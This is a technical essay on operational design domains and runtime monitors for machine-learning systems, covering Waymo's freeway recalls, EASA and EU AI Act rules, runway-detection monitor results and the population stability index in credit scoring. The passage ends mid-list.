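A system may be permitted to operate in conditions it can't reliably handle, as Waymo's record on freeways shows. The ODD that California approved for Waymo includes freeways. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the May events the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks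 or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), Waymo then narrowed its operating scope to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. On 11 November the California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, and Waymo soon stopped using freeways in its other cities too.

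Before the ban, the approved domain included freeways with roadworks, which the cars sometimes handled badly. Since then, the permitted area has excluded all freeways, including long stretches without roadworks where the cars may well drive safely. A tolerance-based rule that used the average error rate over all freeway driving might have allowed freeways both with and without roadworks, because most miles of freeway have none.

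Some limits on where a vehicle may drive have little to do with whether it can drive there safely. In its reasons for new rules on autonomous vehicles, the California DMV describes a ban that keeps certain vehicles off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except when they need those roads to reach their operational design domain. The ban applies however well a vehicle drives on such roads, because its aim is to avoid unnecessary detours through areas such as residential neighbourhoods and school zones.

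A written boundary also affects who is responsible for a failure. Waymo owns its cars and chooses where they go, so it had to report the flood problem as a defect and fix it. If the owner of a Level 3 car switched the system on in conditions the manual excludes, they would probably bear more of the blame, even if the car made the same mistake. How much more would depend on local law and on whether the manufacturer should have made the system refuse to start.

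### One component of an aircraft

A car's ODD describes the whole vehicle, but a vehicle may contain dozens of models that each work under different conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning therefore distinguishes the operational domain, which applies to the complete system, from the ODD, which is the set of conditions under which designers intend a single machine learning component to work.

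EASA's version is also more quantitative than SAE's. Engineers list the component's operating parameters and give each one a range and a distribution. They also record dependencies, where the acceptable range of one parameter changes with the value of another.

A component that finds the runway in a camera image might have an ODD that allows distances from 500 metres to 5 kilometres. The acceptable height would depend on the distance, since an aircraft 300 metres up is reasonably placed at 5 kilometres but far too high at 500 metres. Separate ranges for distance and height would form a box that includes the bad combination of 300 metres up and 500 metres away. The box-shaped domains of chemical models have the same weakness.

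Under EASA's definition, engineers first decide which flights the component is for, then collect data to match, and the match needs to be checked. Although this definition includes a distribution, it differs from the statistical definition, in which the data determine what is normal.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. It plans a further proposal on how to apply the first one in particular parts of the industry. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly leaves aircraft and cars to specialised rules of this kind.

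### Intended purpose in EU law

For many other systems, the AI Act sets the boundary by intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. It states the purpose in the instructions for use and the technical documentation, but its sales material and public statements also count. A company that advertises a tool for all patients would have trouble arguing that a line in the manual excludes children.

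The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Suppose a company sells a model for deciding which adults in an emergency department need treatment first. A busy nurse might well use it for a 15-year-old. The company could have foreseen this misuse and has to consider the risk. It could hardly have expected the hospital to use the model to choose between job applicants, which is also outside the intended purpose.

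An operational design domain (ODD) usually separates the conditions a system is designed for from all others. The AI Act adds a third category, foreseeable misuse, which the provider doesn't endorse but still has duties for. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them where possible. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

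The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow those instructions. A deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and substantially modifying a high-risk system can have the same effect. Legal responsibility shifts even if the model works well for its new purpose.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Many systems used to rank job applicants or prioritize emergency patients for treatment count as high-risk. The duties for such uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

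### Model cards

Developers who publish a model often describe its limits in a model card, a short document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card gives the model's intended uses and users, its performance on different groups, and its out-of-scope uses. The paper compares the out-of-scope entries to warning labels on food and toys. One of its examples is a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

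Their sample card describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. It rules out using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs recorded only whether a face appeared to be smiling. An accuracy test on those labels would not reveal the problem, since the model could recognise every smile and still be useless for telling whether someone is happy.

A model card is much weaker than an operational design domain (ODD) that a regulator enforces. Unless a licence or contract makes the card binding, a user can ignore it, and the developer may never find out. The card also depends on the developer's honesty and imagination, since others may not check it for omissions.

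### Can a list of conditions be complete?

Engineers use machine learning for tasks that nobody can fully specify. If they can't write down what a pedestrian looks like, they probably can't write down every condition in which a pedestrian detector works. Ten conditions with five possible values each have nearly ten million combinations, far more than anyone could test separately. An accident may also depend on a condition that nobody thought to list. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that one of Waymo's two November recalls followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Few authors would think to include that situation in an operational design domain (ODD).

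Ryan and McDermid argue that adding missing entries to the list of conditions would not fully solve the problem. For a physical component, engineers can specify a temperature range, build the part to work within it and use a simple sensor to detect when the temperature is outside that range. A neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions that affect its performance may not match any category a person would think to list. It might work well in fog but fail on a mural. They show a photograph in which a widely used object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus.

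They also cite the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, and a test car's software kept reclassifying her and losing the information about her path. They think a more detailed ODD would close a few gaps at best, and could make things worse by giving engineers false confidence. They would rather examine the trained model to find out where it works. But they admit they don't know how feasible this is, and retraining could change where the model works.

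This is a strong objection to treating the ODD as a description of what a model can do, but a weaker one to using it to limit what the whole system is allowed to attempt. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes an approach in which safety engineers start with requirements for the complete system and use them to work out what each component has to do. The ODD sets out the conditions under which their safety claims are supposed to hold. The model may still have gaps inside the ODD, such as a rare traffic sign that it never learned, but other parts of the system can compensate for some of them. For example, a low speed limit gives a car more time to stop for a pedestrian whom its camera recognises late.

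Many system-level conditions are also easy to check without the model. A car can get its position from satellites, the time from a clock and a flood warning from a weather service. A company can keep its cars away from places where floods are likely without predicting how each flooded road will look on camera.

Such conditions are crude, though. Suppose a flood warning covers 1,000 stretches of road, of which 10 will flood. Excluding all of them avoids every flood but closes 990 usable stretches. If the company excludes only the 200 lowest-lying stretches, and these include 9 of the 10 that flood, it closes 191 usable stretches but leaves one flooded stretch open to its cars. The better choice depends on how bad missing a flooded stretch would be, as with a runtime monitor's threshold.

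Closed freeway lanes are harder to exclude than flood-prone roads because crews can put out cones at short notice. Infobae notes that Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, and that sudden changes to the road can make these maps wrong. This may be why the company's attempt to avoid closures failed within three days. A ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce, since an ordinary map shows which roads are freeways, but it also rules out every trip on an open freeway.

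A checkable list can therefore keep a system away from known dangers, but it provides little evidence of how well the system performs in the remaining conditions. According to CBS News, the California DMV requires such evidence from Waymo before it will consider lifting its ban and letting the company's cars back onto freeways. Waymo must show that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

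## What happens when all three definitions are applied to one system?

Camera-based landing is a good case for comparing the three definitions, because researchers have written an ODD for it, published a large set of training images and tested all three kinds of monitor on one model. A camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the ground ahead. A model called the runway detector draws a box around the runway, another stage finds the runway's corners inside the box, and the system then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners. Most of the results below concern the runway detector.

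### From written conditions to limits on data

Aviation engineers already use numbers to describe the conditions in which an aircraft may fly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do the same for a model. Engineers list conditions outside the aircraft (such as air temperature or the brightness of the scene), quantities that describe the aircraft itself (such as altitude or pitch), and the state of the equipment (such as whether the model must work with a failed sensor). They first set ranges for the whole aircraft, then usually narrow them for its parts.

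In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) applied all three definitions to a drone whose model detects people on a landing site. The drone may fly up to 100 metres high at up to 15 metres per second, with its camera tilted by up to 45°. The model's ODD covers only heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and tilts up to 10°, because people look smaller from higher up and fast flight can blur the picture. Multiplying the three proportions shows that the ODD covers about 4% of the combinations of height, speed and tilt allowed for the drone.

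Kaakai and colleagues use an example with two parameters, altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). A component used during take-off has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4, and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Its developers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of 0 feet or more. They can then sort data by its position relative to the model's ODD:

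| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Well inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
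| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because its authors left out a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The category depends on which part of the system the engineer is considering. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model but an ordinary one for the component, which also has to handle airports below sea level.

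A monitor that checks altitude and speed will accept both the inlier and the novelty. Cross-checking against an independent altimeter might catch the inlier. The novelty is harder to catch because, as Kaakai and colleagues point out, engineers who knew how to detect it would have put the missing parameter in the ODD.

An outlier can also mean the ODD is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If one of them sets off the monitor, either the airline is using the component on an aircraft it wasn't meant for, or the engineers forgot about cargo aircraft when they wrote the limit.

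### Why separate ranges allow too much

The corner case at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet is within the permitted ranges for speed and altitude. It is infeasible because an aircraft at Mach 0 is standing on the ground, and no airport has a runway at 15,000 feet. The two ranges alone describe a rectangle, but the real ODD in this example excludes that corner and is therefore a pentagon.

The excess may be small with two parameters, but it can grow quickly as engineers add more parameters. An ellipse that just fits inside a rectangle fills 79% of it, while the equivalent shape in six dimensions fills only 8% of its box. If a real envelope with six parameters had that shape, a monitor that checked each range separately would accept about twelve times as much space as it should.

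The public dataset for runway detection, called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), had a problem of this kind. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, report that the original method of choosing aircraft positions led to unrealistic landings. In their new version, the limits on yaw (the aircraft's heading relative to the runway) and roll (how far it banks) depend on the distance to the runway:

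| Distance before the runway | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | up to 24° either way | up to 30° either way |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | up to 24° | up to 15° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | up to 18.5° | up to 10° |

Separate ranges wide enough to include every row would allow 30° of roll at any distance, so an aircraft 300 metres from the runway could bank three times as steeply as the table permits. By volume, 46% of the box formed by these three ranges lies outside the real limits.

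### The landing cone and its training images

The ODD for the original LARD images comes from Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*. Its core is a "generic landing approach cone" with six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Angle of descent towards the aiming point | 2.2° to 3.8° |
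| Sideways angle from the runway's centreline | up to 4° either way |
| Yaw | up to 10° either way |
| Pitch | 0° to 8° nose down |
| Roll | up to 10° either way |

Although these ranges are separate, giving the aircraft's position in angles removes much of the excess. A sideways angle of 4° is about 390 metres at the far end of the approach but only 10 metres at the near end, which roughly matches how a pilot's room to manoeuvre shrinks during a landing. If the ODD gave the same positions in metres, with one range each for distance, height and sideways offset, the resulting box would be nearly seven times as large as the cone that the angles define.

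Cappi and colleagues then also required that the runway have the standard stripes at its start and that the whole runway be visible. The aircraft must be in the approach cone of only one runway, so that the detector doesn't have to choose between parallel runways. They excluded night and bad weather because Google Earth Studio, which produced their images, couldn't simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. Normally the data have to match the ODD, but here a limitation of the data also changed the ODD. The reason for this exclusion disappeared when the researchers later added a flight simulator that could produce such images.

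Dario and colleagues checked LARD's 12,212 training images against the cone and found that only 7,868 (64%) were inside it. Cappi and colleagues had shown that the aircraft positions in the training data span the whole cone, but data can do that and still include many cases from outside it. Rotation may partly explain why some images fall outside the cone. According to Bougacha and colleagues, tilting a simulated aircraft about one axis can change its angle about another, so picking each angle from its permitted range can still put the aircraft outside the limits.

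Dario and colleagues removed the 4,344 images outside the cone before training. If they had trained the detector on all 12,212 images, more than a third of the data in its reference distribution would have broken the written rules.

### Where the three regions overlap

Dario and colleagues treat the ODD, the in-distribution data and the model scope as regions of all the images the camera could produce. They draw the ODD as the largest region. The other two lie inside it and partly overlap. This gives them three kinds of threat:

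- An ODD violation is an image taken outside the permitted conditions, such as one from an approach that is too steep.
- An OOD threat is an image inside the ODD that doesn't resemble the training data. A runway in a desert might be one if all the training runways had grass around them.
- An in-distribution error is an ordinary-looking image that the detector gets wrong.

They acknowledge that the real regions need not be nested like this, and the evidence from LARD supports them. The original training data extended well outside the ODD, and a detector's scope can too. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside the ODD. They then tested it on 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was just outside the ODD, with at least one parameter beyond its limit but within twice the limit. The detector still found 4,632.

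Whether this is good depends on the definition. When Bougacha and colleagues also trained a detector on runways just outside the ODD, it found 7,808 of the 8,178. But its average precision on the standard test fell from 0.70 to 0.63, because every detection of a runway outside the ODD counted as a false positive. The detector had become better at recognising runways by any ordinary standard, but worse under the written rule at selecting the ones it was supposed to report. The researchers therefore introduced another score that doesn't automatically penalise such detections.

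### Three monitors in series

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each kind of threat. An image has to pass all of them before the system uses the detector's answer.

1. The cone monitor checks the six parameters. In a real aircraft, the position could come from satellite navigation and the angles from motion sensors. It can't check the weather because LARD doesn't record it.
2. The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, four properties that Torens and colleagues had used on their drone. For each property, it fits a curve to the training images and cuts off the extremes, for example the most extreme 1%. It rejects an image if any of the four values is too extreme.
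3. The activation monitor works like Outside-the-Box. Its boxes surround the numbers that the detector's last layer produced for correct detections in the training data.

The order saves work because the cone and image monitors can reject an image before the detector runs.

The cone monitor uses a normative definition, and the image monitor uses a statistical one. The activation monitor is meant to predict errors, so it is the closest of the three to a tolerance-based rule, although nobody has set a tolerance.

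Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input. They would reclassify most of the familiar scores, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance, because these use a model's outputs or internal features. When such a score is unusual, an engineer can't tell whether the image was strange or the model made an error on an ordinary one. The distinction seems sensible, though most researchers use the term differently.

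### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare such different monitors, Dario and colleagues use three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their general form, these depend on what happens after a prediction. Let S be the total safety score over the rest of the mission and M the total score for carrying out the mission. Then

safety gain = E[S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)]

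residual hazard = E[S(perfect model) − S(with monitor)]

availability cost = E[M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)]

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. Safety gain can be negative, since an unnecessary rejection may itself be dangerous. For example, a landing system that discards a correct runway position just above the ground might force the pilot into a risky manoeuvre.

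Dario and colleagues simplify this by treating every image separately and every error as equally serious. Safety gain is then the share of all images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects.

Because these are shares of all images, a monitor can reduce residual hazard simply by rejecting a lot. One that rejected half the images at random would halve it. To find out whether a monitor picks the right images, one also needs the error rate among the images it accepts:

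error rate among accepted images = residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost)

This is the selective risk used in selective prediction. The error rate among rejected images is the safety gain divided by the share of images rejected.

### Results on ordinary images

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. Each image contained one runway. Dario and colleagues counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it. Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. (They also report that it found 78.1% of the runways, which would make at least 21.9% of the images wrong. The two figures may come from different settings, and the gap is too small to change the conclusions below.)

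In the following table, all figures are percentages. The last two columns are arithmetic from the published results.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate, accepted | Error rate, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 | – |
| Cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 | 22.4 |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Activation | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 37.7 |
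| Cone and image | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| Cone and activation | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 26.7 |
| Image and activation | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 | 23.8 |

With all three monitors, the share of images with an accepted error falls from 20.2% to 10.5%, so the monitors catch about half of the detector's errors. The price is that they also reject correct predictions on 31.1% of images. In approximate numbers of images, the result is:

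| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 215 | 688 | 903 |
| Accepted | 232 | 1,077 | 1,309 |
| Total | 447 | 1,765 | 2,212 |

Most of the halving in errors comes from using fewer images. Among the images that pass all three monitors, 17.7% are wrong, compared with 20.2% before monitoring. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced the residual hazard to 12.0%, not much worse than the 10.5% achieved with the monitors.

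Only the activation monitor is clearly better than chance at rejecting images the model gets wrong. The model is wrong on about 38% of the images that monitor rejects, almost twice the average, and on about 22% of those rejected by the cone or image monitor. With 2,212 images, such a small difference between 22% and the average could easily be chance, especially since images of the same runway resemble each other. Adding the cone and image monitors to the activation monitor raises the share of images rejected from 6.6% to 31.1%, but lowers the error rate among accepted images only from 18.1% to 17.7%.

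The separate monitors' safety gains nearly add up when the monitors work together, but this doesn't prove that each monitor has found a different cause of error. Dario and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that the monitors are complementary, but that evidence is weaker than it seems, because three monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern. If each monitor caught its share of errors independently of the others, the combined safety gain would be 10.2%, slightly more than the 9.7% they observed.

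The image monitor also rejected 19.1% of the test images, more than its design would suggest. If the cutoff was 1% at each end of each property, it should reject at most 8% of images like those in training. The training images showed only 22 runways, so the surroundings of 79 new ones may well have fallen outside the monitor's limits without making the runways harder to detect.

### Should the cone monitor be judged by errors?

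Under the normative definition, the cone monitor's 15.9% loss of availability comes from images it was right to reject. The ODD forbids the approaches shown in those images, so the monitor is supposed to reject them even though the detector found the runway.

The detector's error rate was 22.4% outside the cone and 19.6% inside, which suggests that the edge of the cone has little to do with the detector's ability. The cone is still worth keeping because it describes a normal landing, and an aircraft outside it may need to abandon the landing however well the detector works.

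One can instead judge the other two monitors only on the images that the cone monitor accepts. By the same arithmetic, they reject about a quarter of these images. Three quarters of the rejected predictions are correct, and the error rate falls from 19.6% to 17.7%. Even without counting the cone monitor's rejections, the system's availability is poor.

### Results on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues also altered the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the cone monitor could not detect any of these changes. The table shows some of the results, with the shares of rejected images again calculated from the published figures.

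| Alteration | Detector's error rate | Rejected by image monitor | Rejected by activation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 15.3% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Medium brightness change | 45.1% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 21.0% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% |

In 7 of the 15 settings, the image monitor rejected more than 98% of images. Its residual hazard there is therefore almost zero, as it would be for any monitor that rejected nearly everything. Rejecting nearly every image is right under severe noise, where the detector fails on four images in five, but the monitor does the same under mild noise, where the detector is still right on 68% of images.

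Frosted blur has the opposite problem. At medium strength, the detector's error rate almost doubles, but the monitor rejects about as many images as it does without blur. The detector is wrong on 31% of the rejected images, compared with 39% of all images, so rejecting at random would have worked better. The four properties apparently change too little under this blur.

The activation monitor, which did best on ordinary images, does poorly on noisy ones. With medium noise, the detector is wrong on 60% of images, but on only 20% of those the monitor rejects. Dario and colleagues suggest that whatever disturbs the detector also disturbs a monitor that depends on its internal numbers. Another, simpler reason may be that the monitor examines the numbers behind each box the detector draws, so it may have nothing to examine if noise stops the detector from drawing a box.

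These results are better evidence than those on ordinary images that the monitors complement each other. The image monitor reacts to noise that the activation monitor misses, while the activation monitor detects errors on ordinary images. It therefore makes sense to check for large changes in the image before relying on a monitor inside the detector.

Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare. This is reasonable for noise from a failing camera but less convincing for small changes in brightness, since the monitor rejected 81% of images at the mildest of the three levels.

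Fog is a special case because the ODD already excludes it, so these rejections are correct under the written conditions. The cone monitor arguably should have made them, but it had no weather information, so the statistical monitor happened to enforce part of the normative definition.

### How far the results apply

The poor results are partly due to the choice of detector and monitors. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a very small model chosen because it can run quickly on an aircraft's computers. A larger model would probably make fewer errors, and different ones. The monitors were also deliberately simple. The image monitor checks each property separately, so it misses unusual combinations of properties.

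The test for a correct detection was also strict. It required the area shared by the predicted and true boxes to be at least 70% of the area they cover together, when 50% is more common. A predicted box of exactly the right size fails if it is off to one side by more than about 18% of its width, compared with a third under the usual test. The detector may therefore have found the runway but placed it slightly inaccurately in some of the 20.2% of images counted as wrong. A strict test is sensible because later stages use the box to work out where the aircraft is.

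All the test images were synthetic, and the researchers treated each one separately. A real landing produces a stream of images, so a system could compare successive answers or ignore a single bad one. The 17.7% is therefore not the chance of a failed landing. It could even understate the risk, because an error that persists from one image to the next is much harder to filter out than an isolated one.

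The paper that introduced the three measures warns that they apply only to a particular monitor, model and domain, so the numbers above can't show that cone rules or image statistics are generally poor at finding errors. But Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use, and the results don't suggest that combining simple monitors will fix this by itself.

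### Checking for runway features inside the model

When the activation monitor rejects an image, an engineer learns only that some activations were unusual. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, from May 2026, proposes looking instead for the features that the model's predictions depend on.

Cappi and colleagues had earlier listed such features by hand. They considered a runway's four-sided shape and main markings essential for recognising it. Tyre marks help, but a detector should work without them. It should not have learned to rely on the colour of the surrounding land.

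The newer method looks for a similar distinction in the model itself:

1. The researchers train a model to locate the four corners of a runway. The model divides each picture into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers.
2. They find 512 patterns from which they can approximately rebuild these numbers, using only 8 patterns for each patch.
3. They measure how often each pattern appears in images from four sources, one flight simulator and three collections of aerial or satellite imagery. The half of the patterns whose frequency varies least between sources count as content, because they probably reflect the runway. The other half count as style.
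4. They train a simple classifier to decide from the patterns in an image whether to accept the model's answer. A pattern can count only in favour of accepting, and the classifier rejects by default.

The classifier needed only 34 of the 512 patterns to reach an AUROC of 96%. About 78% of those patterns were content, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The model's corner predictions also relied mostly on content, which accounted for 82% of the total weight.

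However, the test was much easier than the one Dario and colleagues used. The monitor had to accept crops that contained the whole runway and reject crops with all four of its corners outside the frame. The AUROC therefore measures how well the monitor recognises that the runway is missing, not how well it finds errors when the runway is in view.

Half of the test images had an average corner error above 1.9 pixels, and according to the paper, errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position out by hundreds of metres. An image with an error that large may still show the runway clearly and contain all the right patterns, so the monitor could accept an answer that is too inaccurate to use for a landing.

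High reliance on content doesn't show that a model is accurate. A version trained from scratch placed 80% of its weight on content, almost the same as the main version, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with the main version's 1.9.

The split between content and style also depends on the four sources differing enough. If all four show clear skies, a pattern that responds to clear sky will look like content, and the monitor may treat good weather as evidence that the model has found a runway. The paper acknowledges this problem and says the method has been tried on only one task and one type of model. A harder test would use only images with a visible runway and measure whether corner errors are larger on the images the monitor rejects than on those it accepts.

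## Who sets the numerical limits, and who may change them?

The landing experiments depended on numbers that the researchers chose, such as the 70% overlap a predicted box needed to count as correct. In commercial use, a limit may come from custom, from a calculation that starts with an acceptable accident rate, or from an agreement with a regulator. The source of a limit largely determines who can change it and what evidence they need.

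### The population stability index

Banks use models called scorecards to estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. They also check whether their current borrowers resemble the ones they used to build the model, usually with the population stability index (PSI). *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that banks typically do this before they know how the recent borrowers have performed.

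An analyst sorts the scores into bins and compares the share of borrowers in each bin then and now:

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share in bin j when the bank built the model and pⱼ is the current share. A bin adds nothing if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if the share moves in either direction. Suppose there are two bins, each with half of the original borrowers:

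- If the split changes to 60/40, the PSI is 0.1 × ln 1.2 − 0.1 × ln 0.8 = 0.04.
- If it changes to 75/25, the PSI is 0.25 × ln 1.5 − 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.27.

By custom, a bank takes no action if the value is below 0.1, investigates if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and considers rebuilding the model if it is above 0.25. The bank would therefore ignore the first change and consider a new scorecard after the second.

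*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name "population stability index" (PSI) and its two thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. Lewis used the thresholds in an example but didn't connect them to a particular size of shift or to the chance of a false alarm. Other authors cite a 2006 textbook by Siddiqi for the same numbers, and Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* puts the upper threshold at 0.2. A change to 72/28 has a PSI of 0.21, so it is severe by Minitab's rule but moderate by Lewis's.

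The PSI measures changes in how borrowers are distributed across score bins, not changes in the scorecard's errors. Suppose borrowers are split evenly between two bins, and 10% of those in the low-score bin and 2% of those in the high-score bin default, as the scorecard predicts. If the high-score bin grows to three quarters of all borrowers, the overall default rate falls from 6% to 4%. If the low-score bin grows to three quarters instead, the rate rises to 8%. The PSI is 0.27 in both cases, and the scorecard's predictions for each bin are still correct. But if a recession doubles the default rate in both bins and the split stays even, the PSI is 0, although the scorecard now predicts only half of the defaults.

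### Sample size and bins

The PSI of a small sample can be large by chance. If the population hasn't changed, the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of borrowers. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 borrowers and 0.018 for 500.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the PSI reaches 0.25, first with no shift and then with a moderate one, for which the true value of the index was 0.1:

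| Borrowers | No shift, 5 bins | No shift, 10 bins | Moderate shift, 5 bins | Moderate shift, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

A bank with 50 borrowers and ten bins would have almost a one-in-four chance of being told to rebuild a model for no reason. Some banks do have portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers.

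Potgieter and colleagues also object that in large samples the rule almost never flags the moderate shift. This criticism is weaker, because the true index is 0.1 and a large sample should give a value near that. The 0.25 threshold may be too high, but nobody can tell without knowing how much harm the shift does.

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use the limits without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real shifts. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), the right limit falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of bins. With ten bins, a conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate would put the limit at roughly 0.34 for 50 borrowers and 0.034 for 500. For a million borrowers it would be 0.000017, so the test would flag differences too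 small to matter.

The choice of bins can also hide a change completely. Suppose four bins each hold 25% of borrowers, and the shares change to 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. The PSI is 0.42. If the analyst had merged the first bin with the second and the third with the fourth, each merged bin would still hold 50%, and the PSI would be 0.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank first decide how far the share of any bin may move, for example by 5 percentage points. Their test then checks for a bigger shift, using a threshold that depends on the sample size and the number of bins. The bank still has to choose the 5 points, but it can work out how a shift of that size could affect its losses. If each bin's default rate stays the same, the overall rate can change by at most the permitted shift times the sum of the bins' default rates. With five bins whose default rates are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and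 15%, the sum is 30%, so a shift of 5 points can change the overall rate by at most 1.5 points. This bound doesn't hold if the bins' default rates change, and a recession could double them all.

### Working back from a safety target

Engineers can instead start with how often an accident is acceptable. Suppose a system may cause a hazard at most once in 100,000 uses, and an independent check catches 99% of the model's hazardous errors. One error in 100 gets past the check, so the model's hazardous error rate can be at most

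0.00001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000 uses. In a million uses, the model makes 1,000 such errors and the check misses 10 of them, which is exactly the limit.

This calculation fails if the check tends to miss the same cases as the model. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors happen in thick fog, where the check catches only half. It misses 100 errors in fog and 8 of the other 800, so the system causes 108 hazards, nearly 11 times the limit. Testing the model and the check separately might not reveal this, because the model still makes only 1 hazardous error in 1,000 uses, and the check may well catch 99% of errors in a test without fog. The landing system may have had the same weakness, since the activation monitor did poorly on the noisy images that also confused the detector.

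Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a limit in this way for an aircraft's emergency braking system. A model looks for No Entry signs in camera images while the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilots if they approach a restricted area. The pilots are also watching for signs, so the safety analysis treats a faulty warning as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows 1 in 1,000 flight hours. From there, the calculation goes as follows:

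1. The analysts divide the allowance among the parts of the system that could fail. Missed signs get 4 in 10,000 flights.
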